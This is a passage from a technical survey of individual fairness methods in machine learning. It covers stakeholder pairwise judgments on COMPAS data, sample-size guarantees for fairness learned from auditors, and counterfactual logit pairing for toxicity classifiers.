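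The classifiers cannot settle like this when the two people in a pair have different outcomes. Suppose Amira repaid and Ben defaulted. Approving only Amira is optimal when the difference between the multipliers is below 0.01, and approving only Ben is optimal when it is above 0.01. The classifiers therefore alternate between the two decisions.

The final policy is fair because it averages over the rounds. If half of the classifiers approve only Amira and half approve only Ben, each person is approved with probability 0.5, and the expected number of mistakes on the pair is one. Approving both or neither also makes one mistake. With γ = 0.1, the probabilities can be 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the expected number of mistakes to 0.9.

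### Convergence and the number of oracle calls

Let C_λ be the constraint-setter's total budget for multipliers, C_τ the highest price it may set on excess, and ν the approximation error, which the user chooses. Jung and colleagues prove that

T = ((2 C_λ √(log n) + C_τ) / ν)²

calls to the oracle are enough to find a policy with three properties:

- Its error on the training data is at most 2ν above that of the best policy that satisfies the constraints.
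- No gap exceeds γ + e_ij by more than (1 + 2ν) / C_λ.
- The weighted average excess is at most η + (1 + 2ν) / C_τ.

The second property depends on the budget C_λ because the constraint-setter could have put all of it on the worst violation, making the penalty C_λ times that violation. Near the game's equilibrium, this penalty is at most the accuracy the learner gained by breaking the constraint, plus 2ν. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gain is at most 1, and the worst violation is therefore at most (1 + 2ν)/C_λ.

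The guarantee requires many oracle calls. For 5,829 people, an error within two percentage points of the best and gaps within 0.05 of the limit require ν = 0.01 and budgets of about 20.4, for which the formula gives about 200 million calls. The number of people has little effect, since 100 people would still need about 117 million calls. The total depends mostly on ν and the budgets, and halving ν alone quadruples it.

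In practice, Jung and colleagues' algorithm converged much sooner, within 1,000 rounds in a run they describe as typical. The theorem did not strictly apply there, because they used a heuristic for linear classifiers.

### Forty-three students judge defendants

Jung and colleagues tried the method on the COMPAS records of 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Police arrested 46% of these defendants for a new offence within two years. Forty-three undergraduates at a research university judged pairs of defendants. Each read a description of the data and the prediction task, then saw 50 randomly chosen pairs in a web application.

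For each defendant, the application showed sex, age, race, three tallies of juvenile offences, the number of prior adult offences, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. One pair consisted of a 25-year-old white man with six priors and a 29-year-old black man with ten, both charged with felonies. The students didn't see whether either man had reoffended.

The students said only whether the two should be treated equally, so the study did not test the one-sided answers. They received no guidance on what fairness meant. A student could, for example, ignore race or discount a black defendant's record on the grounds that police watch black neighbourhoods more closely.

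The researchers then trained a separate policy for each student. They set η to zero, so the constraint applied to every pair the student had marked as equal, and varied γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the two defendants in each marked pair must receive the same predicted probability, and at γ = 1 there is no constraint.

The curve of error against γ differed greatly from student to student. For some students, a slight increase in error allowed a large reduction in unfairness. For others, the curve was close to a straight line, which is the worst possible case because anyone can achieve it without a fairness algorithm, by mixing the most accurate model with a prediction that is the same for everybody.

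Jung and colleagues report that the error ranged from 0.32 without constraints to 0.5 under the hardest ones. An exact solution would never have an error above 0.46, because predicting that nobody will reoffend is wrong for only 46% of these defendants and satisfies every student's constraints. A policy that uses the most accurate model 30% of the time and this constant prediction otherwise keeps every gap within 0.3. Its error is 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.46, or about 0.42, whatever constraints the student set.

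### Why some students' constraints cost more

Students who marked more pairs as equal generally got less accurate policies. At γ = 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error was about 0.69. The number of constraints explained only part of the variation, since the error still differed by nearly eight percentage points among students with about 16 constraints.

Error correlated less strongly, at 0.489, with the number of pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other did not. Jung and colleagues had expected these pairs to cause the increase in error, because equal predictions for them must be at least partly wrong. They conclude that the difficulty depends on the nature of the constraints, rather than on how many there are or how many conflict with the outcomes.

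Some of the variation may also be due to chance. If the application drew 50 new pairs for each student, as the description suggests, hardly any two students judged the same pair, because the dataset contains about 17 million pairs. One student may have seen more difficult pairs than another without having a different idea of fairness. A cleaner comparison would show everybody the same pairs.

The large accuracy losses in the study are partly due to the choice of a linear model. Each student judged at most 100 defendants. A model flexible enough to single them out could give all of them the same prediction and leave everyone else's unchanged, which would add at most 1.7 percentage points to the error. A linear model cannot do this, because changing one defendant's prediction usually changes those of many others with similar records. A more flexible model might satisfy the same constraints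 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it might also protect nobody outside the judged pairs. Jung and colleagues' generalisation theorem addresses that risk.

The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student, as if the students were a panel. Enforcing all of them gave the worst-case straight line, as some individual students' constraints had. The researchers then set γ to zero and varied η instead, so that the learner could choose which constraints to break. The learner reached the unconstrained error of 0.32 when the average violation was about 25%.

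Jung and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all of the conflict with accuracy. This is reasonable if the most accurate policy is a single classifier, since each of its gaps is either 0 or 1. The accurate model would then satisfy about three quarters of the students' judgments without any fairness constraint, and completely violate the other 360 or so. The result does not show that those 360 judgments were mistakes, and they may include the cases in which the students most wanted to change an accurate model's decisions.

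The last comparison was with group fairness. As the students' judgments were enforced more strictly, the difference in false positive rates between African-American and Caucasian defendants shrank, but this pattern was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. This is partly because strict constraints push the policy towards constant predictions, which give every group the same false positive rate. A bank that wants a guarantee on group rates can add group constraints to the same game.

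All these results were measured on the policies' training data. Jung and colleagues also stress that the students were not people COMPAS affects, and present the study as a template for work with real stakeholders, such as prison inmates.

### Inconsistent and prejudiced judges

One objection is that the method will enforce whatever prejudices the judges hold. In the version published in 2021, Jung and colleagues reply that the method is meant to implement what stakeholders believe is fair, so stakeholders who report their views truthfully should consider the resulting model unbiased. Jung and colleagues regard bias and fairness as subjective in this context and cite support from ethics and normative economics. They argue that anyone who wants an objective standard of neutrality should pursue it through the choice of stakeholders and the way they are questioned.

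This reply does not settle the matter, because it assumes that people who have judged 50 pairs would approve of how the resulting model treats thousands of others. The students in the study never saw their models, so the study did not test this assumption. A panel's members may also disagree, and if η is above zero, the learner will override some of them. Those members have no reason to consider the result unbiased. The people whom a prejudiced judgment harms may also not be among the stakeholders.

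The answer format affects how much harm a prejudiced judge can do. A loan officer who dislikes Ben's ethnic group could use the one-sided answers to require every other applicant to do at least as well as Ben. If the only options are "equal" and "not equal", the officer cannot demand an advantage for anyone, but can still deny Ben protection by answering "not equal" in every comparison that includes him. The officer could also declare him equal to applicants with much worse records.

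Inconsistent judgments are easier to correct than prejudiced ones. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), which also starts from pairwise judgments, treats them as subjective and noisy and suggests combining answers from many people. Averaging reduces random errors but preserves any prejudice that most judges share.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how people arrive at such judgments. The researchers interviewed eight social work students, most of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. All 12 compared the same 14 pairs of synthetic cases and said whether an algorithm should give both cases in a pair the same priority for investigation or put one first.

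The participants were unanimous on only one pair, in which one case involved a more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. Some said a younger child is less able to tell anyone what is happening, while others thought age alone should make no difference. Participants agreed much more when the cases differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the alleged perpetrator's gender, and most then wanted equal priority.

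Individual participants were fairly consistent. When Cheng and colleagues asked whether a given group fairness rule should apply to each of five attributes, such as race and age, participants gave the same answer for 88% of the attributes on average. Many also referred to the pairs they had judged when explaining their views on groups. This suggests that much of the disagreement between participants was about principles, and that asking each person more questions would not remove it.

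The quality of the answers probably depends on how much the two files differ. Participants reported being overloaded when many details differed at once. Some invented stories to fill gaps in the files. One participant counted the factors in favour of each case and chose the one that led two to one. Random pairs from a real dataset, like those in the COMPAS study, usually differ in several ways, so they may produce more answers like these than carefully matched pairs.

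Asking for absolute decisions doesn't avoid the problem. The 20 former jurors in the study by Wang and colleagues granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual jurors' rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. A designer who follows Jung and colleagues' advice to deal with bias by choosing the stakeholders therefore has much influence over the result. Shah makes that choice explicit by recording a separate standard for each community, but leaves open who should define the communities.

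## What the guarantees say about people who were never audited

An auditor who sees four applicants in each of 10,000 rounds sees 60,000 pairs. If the bank then uses what it learned to score a million applicants, individual fairness applies to all of the roughly 500 billion pairs they form. Collecting judgments in advance also leaves most pairs unjudged. Whether fairness on a sample carries over to the population is a question of generalisation.

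### Fairness for all but a few pairs

No sample can rule out every violation, because a policy may mistreat people too rare to appear in it. The guarantees therefore allow some exceptions. A policy is (α, β)-fair if, for two people x and x' picked independently at random from the population,

Pr[ |π(x) − π(x')| > d(x, x') + α ] ≤ β

The tolerance α is the same as before, and β is the share of pairs that may exceed it. In the earlier batch of Amira, Ben, Carla and Dev, two of the six pairs were in violation at α = 0.10. If a third of all pairs in the population were also in violation, β would have to be at least 1/3.

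### The benchmark with a known metric

The definition comes from Rothblum and Yona's *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018), which uses α for the share of pairs and γ for the tolerance. Their learner has access to the metric, so it can count any policy's violations in a random sample of people. They prove that if the sample is large enough, the share of violating pairs in it is close to the share in the population for every policy in the class at once. The learner can then search for the most accurate policy that looks fair on the sample.

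If the tolerance and the share of violating pairs may each be off by ε, the required sample is of order 1/ε⁴. An accuracy guarantee alone requires about 1/ε². Fairness requires the larger sample because a pair either exceeds the limit or doesn't, so a tiny change in a policy's predictions can push many pairs over it. Rothblum and Yona replace this jump with a ramp of width ε. The ramp has slope 1/ε, which magnifies the usual sampling error of 1/√m to 1/(ε√m), where m is the number of people. Keeping the magnified error below ε requires m to be at least about 1/ε⁴.

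Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 people at ε = 0.1 and 160,000 at ε = 0.05. The theorem's constants are large, so ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence actually requires at least 63 million people.

Rothblum and Yona also show that requiring β = 0 can make learning computationally infeasible. Suppose every applicant has one hidden twin at distance 0 with the opposite repayment outcome, and is at distance 1 from everyone else. A perfectly fair policy must treat twins alike, so it is wrong half the time. Under a second metric, there are no twins, and a rule that reads a single feature is perfectly fair and accurate. They use cryptography to construct the two metrics so that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, even given the metric's full description. An efficient learner that must never be unfair therefore has to make useless predictions in both cases.

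The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Rothblum and Yona concede that the metrics are contrived. The result rules out a perfectly fair, efficient learner that works for every metric, but it does not rule out one that works for the metrics people actually hold.

### Why an auditor's reports need a different proof

A bank with an auditor cannot count violations for every policy it might consider, because the auditor has commented only on deployed policies, each on a single batch. The bank also chose each of those policies in response to the auditor's earlier comments.

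Bechavod and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee for just one policy, the average of all those the bank deployed:

π_avg(x) = (π₁(x) + π₂(x) + … + π_T(x)) / T

To use it, the bank picks one of the T rounds at random for each new applicant and applies that round's policy.

The proof relies on the bank fixing each policy before the batch arrives. If applicants are random draws from one population, each batch is then an independent test of that policy. Let β_t be the share of pairs in the population on which round t's policy violates fairness. Each pair in a batch of four is a violation with probability β_t, so the auditor reports something with probability at least β_t. The expected number of reports over the whole run is therefore at least B = β₁ + … + β_T.

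The bank may, by chance, have received fewer reports than expected. Azuma's inequality limits how far a running total is likely to stray from its expectation, even when each step depends on earlier ones. Here the shortfall is at most √(2T ln(2/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, that is 272 reports, so if V rounds had a report, B is at most V + 272.

### Why the average can be less fair than its parts

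Suppose the bank alternates between a rule that approves only Amira and a rule that approves Amira and Ben. As before, the auditor considers Ben similar to both Amira and Dev, but considers Amira and Dev very different from each other. The first rule creates a violation only between Amira and Ben, and the second only between Ben and Dev. The average policy approves Amira, Ben and Dev with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0, so both pairs have a gap of 0.5 and are in violation.

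In the worst case, violations add up like this over all the rounds and the average policy's share of violating pairs is B, which is a useless bound once B reaches 1.

Bechavod and colleagues get a better bound by allowing the average policy a slightly larger tolerance, α + q/T, for some whole number q. On any pair, a policy that stays within the auditor's limit has a gap of at most the distance plus α, and a policy that exceeds it has a gap of at most 1. The average gap can exceed the distance by more than α + q/T only if at least q of the T policies exceed the limit on that pair. The shares β_t add up to B, so the pairs on which q or more policies exceed the limit make up at most B/q of the population. The average policy is therefore (α + q/T, B/q)-fair.

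With 100 reports in 10,000 rounds, B is at most 372, and the bank can choose among guarantees such as these:

| q | Added tolerance | Share of pairs that may exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The two terms are equal at √(B/T). If B grows like √T, both shrink like T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This matches the 1/ε⁴ rate for a known metric, even though the auditor never states a distance. The average policy's accuracy converges faster. After 10,000 rounds, its error rate exceeds that of the best fair policy by at most the combined-loss regret per applicant plus 0.06.

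For exponential weights with the billion approval rules from the earlier example, both fairness terms drop below 1 only after about 62,000 rounds, and they reach 0.1 after about 620 million. After the run, a bank can count its reports and use the actual V instead of this forecast.

The bound on B also supports a simpler option, in which the bank could draw one round at random and use that round's policy for everyone. The expected share of violating pairs is then B/T, or at most 0.037 in the example, with no added tolerance. However, the bank might draw one of the worse policies.

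### Generalising from stored judgments

Jung and colleagues can follow the known-metric argument more closely, because a program can check stored answers against any policy. For a random ordered pair, they measure unfairness as

w × max(0, π(x) − π(x') − γ)

where w is again the share of stakeholders who asked for the constraint and γ is the slack. They prove that with enough people and enough judged pairs, the average of this quantity over the judged pairs is close to its average over the population, for all policies in the class at once.

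Standard theorems don't cover this case because the judged pairs overlap and there are infinitely many policies, since a policy can mix classifiers in any proportions. Jung and colleagues approximate each policy by a mixture of a limited number of classifiers and then count those mixtures. Their number depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of people to whom its classifiers can give every possible combination of decisions. A model that can single out 100 judged defendants in this way has a VC dimension of at least 100, so the theorem requires more data before its guarantee applies to that model.

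Even for a simple model, such as a linear rule on nine features (VC dimension 10), the formula requires about 6.5 billion people and 170 million judged pairs to guarantee that the two averages differ by at most 0.1. The 43 students in the study judged 2,150 pairs in total. Worst-case formulas usually require more data than is necessary, but the study measured nothing on new defendants, so it provides no evidence of how much more.

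Averaging over stakeholders also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the population average is 0.01. Then at most 10% of pairs can both have a constraint that every stakeholder asked for and exceed γ by more than 0.1. But if only one stakeholder in ten asked for each constraint, the same average allows every pair to exceed γ by 0.1. The theorem extends the panel's views to new applicants, but it does not establish whether a different panel would agree.

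### What one applicant can count on

If Ben applies after the audit has ended, neither theorem guarantees anything about him in particular. Rothblum and Yona show how to turn a bound on the share of pairs in violation into a bound on the share of people affected. If β = 0.01, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% with more than half of it, though Ben could be among that 2%.

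The same calculation shows that any group whose share of the population is much larger than β is protected, including groups nobody defined in advance. Smaller groups can have no protection. At β = 0.01, a policy could treat half a percent of the population (5,000 people in a million) unfairly compared with everyone else and still meet the guarantee.

A low β can also make a rule look fairer than it is, because β counts all pairs, including those so different that no difference in treatment would be a violation. In the hidden twins example, the rule that uses one feature treats every applicant the opposite way from their twin, who is their only equal. But two random people are almost never twins, so the rule is still (α, β)-fair for a tiny β.

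By the same arithmetic, a bank that approves 95% of applicants by an arbitrary yes-or-no rule gives different answers to 9.5% of random pairs, so it is (α, 0.1)-fair under every possible metric without any audit. A guarantee with β = 0.1 is therefore uninformative for this bank's customers. It is more informative where similar pairs are common, as in the COMPAS study, where students wanted equal treatment for at least a third of the pairs they saw.

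For Ben, Jung and colleagues' guarantee is weaker still, because a severe violation counts for little if few stakeholders object to it. An applicant is in a better position if the auditor checked their batch and reported no violation.

### The conditions behind the auditor's guarantee

The theorem for the average policy assumes, as before, that R ≥ 0, which means that the bank gains no accuracy over the best fair policy in rounds without a violation. This assumption is used only to predict that there will be few reports. In the earlier example where it fails, with one violation in 25 rounds, the best bound on B/T is about 0.04, and the two balanced terms never fall below 0.2 however long the bank runs. The average policy in that example is fairer than the bound implies, because its gaps stay near the auditor's limit, but the proof has to allow for every violation being as large as possible.

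The bank must also deploy the average policy. The theorem doesn't cover the newest policy, even though that policy has learned from the most data and would be the bank's natural choice. The auditor might have objected to it in the next batch.

The argument still works if the auditors' standards change from round to round, as long as nobody adjusts a standard after seeing that round's batch. The distance in the guarantee is then the average of the distances the auditors used. A new applicant whose standard is stricter than that average may still have a legitimate complaint.

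The most demanding condition is that all applicants, during the audit and afterwards, are independent draws from one population. Jung and colleagues' theorem also requires this. Bechavod gives several reasons why the condition often fails in lending and hiring. People change their applications, or decide whether to apply, in response to the policy. A recession changes who can repay. A loan granted this year affects the borrower's finances, and perhaps those of people nearby, when they apply next year.

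### When the population changes

Suppose a policy treats 1% of applicants unfairly compared with everyone, and treats all other pairs fairly. About 2% of pairs then violate the fairness condition. If the bank opens branches in a new region and this group grows to 10% of its applicants, the share of violating pairs rises to 19%, although the policy hasn't changed.

Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, measured a related effect on US census data, using a known metric. For each person, they calculated an upper limit on how much a neural network's prediction could differ for anyone within a small distance, then averaged these limits. They had trained the networks to keep this average low. Between the original population and the worst of the populations from other places or years, the average rose from 0.040 to 0.090 for predicting employment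 and from 0.162 to 0.253 for predicting health insurance.

Also training against nearby populations reduced the shifted figures to 0.006 and 0.042, and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. But Wicker and colleagues need the metric to calculate these limits, so a bank with only an auditor's reports cannot use their method. For group fairness, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much violations can grow if the population changes by no more than a known amount. Nobody seems to have proved a similar bound for policies learned from an auditor's reports.

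A bank that expects its applicant population to change can keep using the auditor. The bounds on the number of violations during learning hold even if an adversary chooses the applicants, so a shift in the population doesn't invalidate them. However, they cover only the batches the auditor continues to examine.

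## Penalising classifiers for different answers to counterfactual pairs

An auditor has to keep examining batches, and a panel of stakeholders can judge only a limited number of pairs. Counterfactual pairs avoid both limits because a developer can make one from any input and penalise the model for answering the two versions differently. The developer still has to decide what else should change along with the protected attribute, and whether the two versions should get the same answer.

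### A causal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if its prediction would have the same distribution had that person belonged to a different group. For a person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every outcome y and every other possible value a', this means

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

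Here Ŷ is the prediction and U is the unobserved background factors. The subscript A←a' means that we set the attribute A to a' in a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, suppose a driver's preference for red is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, finding the counterfactual takes three steps:

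1. Infer the background factor from the data: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A: X = 2 + 0 = 2.

The insurer could set its prices by X alone, or by X − A, which recovers the driver's aggressiveness:

| Pricing rule | Actual driver | Causal counterfactual | Only the race entry changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| X − A | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first rule does not use race, yet it charges this driver more than it would have if the driver were of another race. The second rule uses race and is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues conclude that leaving out the protected attribute can introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world.

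The last column shows a cruder edit, in which the developer changes the race entry but not the car. The unfair rule passes this test and the fair one fails, so for data about people, a simple swap can give the opposite result from the causal definition.

The causal definition relies on the equations instead of a similarity metric, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations requires strong assumptions. An insurer who believed that race did not influence car colour would calculate different counterfactuals and might approve the first rule.

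### Swapping words in a text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid the causal model by working with text. They predict whether an online comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

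They start from a list of identity terms, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". For a comment x that contains one of them, the set Φ(x) holds the copies in which another term from the list takes its place. A classifier f is fair with respect to this list if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε for every comment x and every copy x' in Φ(x)

The developer changes only the word, so the test needs no equations but is narrower than the causal one. It misses comments that refer to a group without naming it, and it produces nonsense when a word has a second meaning. Single-word swaps also cannot turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple".

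### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compare three ways to make a classifier pass this test. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the input shows that a comment mentions some group but not which one. Augmentation adds the edited copies to the training data with the same labels as the originals.

The third method, counterfactual logit pairing, is a counterfactual-pair penalty. A logit is the score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability p, and it equals ln(p / (1 − p)). If g(x) is the logit and J the ordinary classification loss, the model minimises

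Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x')|

where both sums run over the training comments, y is a comment's label, and E is the average over its copies x' in Φ(x). To save computation, Garg and colleagues draw one random copy of each comment instead of averaging over all of them.

Take the non-toxic comment "Some people are gay" and suppose the random copy says "straight". With the original classifier, the logits are ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 and −3.89, so they differ by 7.78. The classification loss is −ln(1 − 0.98) = 3.91. At λ = 1 the total is 11.69, two thirds of it from the penalty. Garg and colleagues list the scores that each method's classifier gives these two sentences, from which we can calculate the same loss:

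| Classifier | "gay" | "straight" | Classification loss | Difference in logits | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 7.78 | 11.69 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.71 | 3.61 | 5.32 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Augmentation probably has less effect than logit pairing because it never compares the two sentences. The copy about straight people is labelled "non-toxic", which the original classifier already predicts with 98% confidence, so training on that copy changes the classifier very little. Logit pairing penalises the difference between the classifier's logits for the two sentences.

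Equal treatment also raised the score of the harmless sentence about straight people from 0.02 to 0.14 with logit pairing and to 0.61 with blindness. At a threshold of 0.5, the blind classifier would remove both sentences.

### The toxicity experiment

Garg and colleagues presented their results at a conference in 2019. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, small even for the time, trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters. They measured fairness on comments from another internet forum, where identity terms are more common. They used 35 of their 50 terms in training and held out 12 to test whether fairness would extend to new words. They used the other three, which were two-word phrases, only for evaluation.

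The main measure is the average difference in predicted probability between a comment and its copies. The first two columns below give this difference for non-toxic comments. The last two columns show how much identity terms differ in the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags and the share of non-toxic comments that it does not flag.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | Group gap, toxic caught | Group gap, non-toxic left alone |
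|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

On the terms it trained with, logit pairing removed 95% of the gap at λ = 1, compared with 9% for augmentation. On held-out terms, it removed only 16% at λ = 5. This suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to ignore the 35 training terms. Its internal representations of those terms also became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.87, where 1 means that two terms' vectors point in the same direction, so logit pairing had nearly the same effect on them as blindness.

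Overall performance hardly changed, with every method scoring an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. But this AUC was measured on the Wikipedia test set, where fewer comments contain identity terms, so it is a poor measure of performance on the comments that the penalty affects most. Among comments that do mention a group, the methods that closed the gap flagged fewer non-toxic comments but also caught fewer toxic ones. The drop in toxic comments caught varied across groups, which is why the third column gets worse as λ rises. The lightest penalty was the only setting that improved on the original classifier in all four columns.

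### When the two versions deserve different answers

Some of the missed comments were toxic because of the word the penalty taught the classifier to ignore. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which is not an insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. If the classifier must give both sentences the same score, it either flags the harmless one or misses the insult.

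To see how often this happened, they compared how the original classifier and the one trained at λ = 5 labelled toxic comments containing identity terms. The penalised classifier got 83 comments wrong that the original had got right, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

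Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the new errors. The other 56 may have a simpler cause. Terms such as "gay" appear often in toxic training comments, so a classifier that relies on them catches some abuse for the wrong reason. Once the penalty removes that signal, toxic comments with no other obvious sign of toxicity may score below the threshold.

Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric pairs from the penalty by applying it only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that most copies of a harmless comment will also be harmless, while a toxic comment may be toxic because of the group it names. But a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

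It also failed because the penalty narrowed the gap on toxic comments, even though it was never applied to them. At λ = 1, that gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier represents "gay" in the same way wherever the word appears, so training it to treat "gay" and "straight" alike in harmless comments carries over to insults. A classifier may therefore stop distinguishing the two comments in a pair even when the penalty leaves that pair out.

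### Choosing better pairs

Most later research has tried to improve the list of pairs. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to decide which swaps make sense. In its example, a hateful demand that Mexicans go back to their countries keeps its meaning if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but no longer makes sense as an attack on the group if it is replaced with "women".

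For each sentence, they substitute each of 77 group terms and use GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to estimate how probable the result is. They keep a copy only if it is at least as probable as the original. A sentence built on a stereotype about one group is usually less probable with any other group in it, so it yields few or no pairs. The method deliberately relies on the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text, as the researchers acknowledge.

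They tested this on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. On Gab, their classifier had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as without the penalty. F1 combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Pairing only the non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had tried, lowered the score to 70.0. On neutral template sentences, the average difference in logits fell from 1.99 to 0.87 with the filter, but only to 1.98 with the non-hateful rule. The methods ranked in the same order on Stormfront.

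The human check on the filter was weak. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, agreed with the filter's choice between two swaps 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The filtered penalty also reduced the average difference on stereotypical sentences from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the method was supposed to let answers differ on these sentences. As in Garg and colleagues' experiment, the penalty seems to have affected pairs it was not applied to.

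How well the filter works also depends on the language. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) found that it accepted ungrammatical Dutch, because Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun. It also turned a comment about coming out as female into one about coming out as young. The paper added the copies to the training data instead of using a penalty, and compared the filter with three other ways of generating them. With all four, the gap on harmless templates such as "hug [group]" fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less, but the gap on toxic ones such as "destroy [group]" rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. Asymmetry doesn't justify the increase, because these templates should count as toxic whichever group they name. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise to the training data.

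In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) instead lengthened the list, starting with ten pairs of identity terms and adding others that occur in similar contexts. Their loss has one penalty for the difference between a comment and its swapped copy, and another for the difference between the comment and a copy with identity terms masked. With both penalties, the average gap on toxicity data fell from 0.0084 to 0.0008, and overall accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.5%. But accuracy on toxic comments fell from 82.7% to 73.3%. Overall accuracy could still rise because non-toxic comments are far more common.

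### Asking people about the pairs

Asking people is a more direct way to find out which pairs deserve equal treatment. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* generated pairs by swapping words, by training a model to rewrite a comment about one group so that it mentions another, and by prompting GPT-3 to do the same. Nine crowdworkers then judged each of 720 pairs, and 83% to 86% of their answers favoured equal treatment, depending on how the pairs were generated.

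The generated pairs were useful because they covered more kinds of change. A classifier trained on swaps of Garg and colleagues' 50 terms gave both members of a pair the same label for 98.3% of word-swap pairs, but for only 86.3% of pairs from the rewriting model. A classifier trained on the rewriting model's pairs did so for about 95% of both kinds. More varied pairs may therefore partly remedy the poor results on held-out words.

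Removing the asymmetric pairs proved harder. The researchers collected judgments on 5,490 pairs and trained a second model to predict which other pairs people would want treated differently. When tested on new pairs, the model identified only 29% of those that people would want treated differently. In many of the pairs it identified, the name of a group had replaced "boys" or "man". For example, "You boys don't go fishing" is friendly teasing, but "You Hindus don't go fishing" can sound like mockery.

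Without a penalty, the toxicity classifier gave the same label to 82.1% of the pairs that people wanted treated alike. Logit pairing raised this to 96.5% when it used all the generated pairs and to 97.4% when it used only the filtered ones, but the gap between those two figures is within the margin of error. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, fell from 88.2% to 85.9% in both cases. The filter had few bad pairs to remove, since people approved of nearly four fifths of the generated pairs. Filtering helped more when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. It then raised balanced accuracy from 71% to 79%, although the unfiltered results varied widely between runs.

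For toxicity, then, a few thousand human judgments helped less than a wider range of automatically generated pairs. Human judgments should help more in tasks where people reject a larger share of the pairs.

### Penalties that need no pairs

Some attributes are spread too widely through a text to edit. A developer can replace "gay" with "straight", but cannot easily change the tone of a whole review while preserving everything else. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ask in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* what a developer can do with ordinary data, where each text has only one version and its attribute is recorded.

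Their answer is to penalise statistical differences that a classifier could not have if it ignored the attribute. Which differences those are depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When someone writes a film review to explain a rating, the rating causes the text. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier whose answers never change with the attribute must satisfy one of two conditions:

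- If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. In fairness research this is called equalised odds.
- If the text causes the label, and the attribute and label are associated only because they share a common cause, predictions must be independent of the attribute overall. This is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity.

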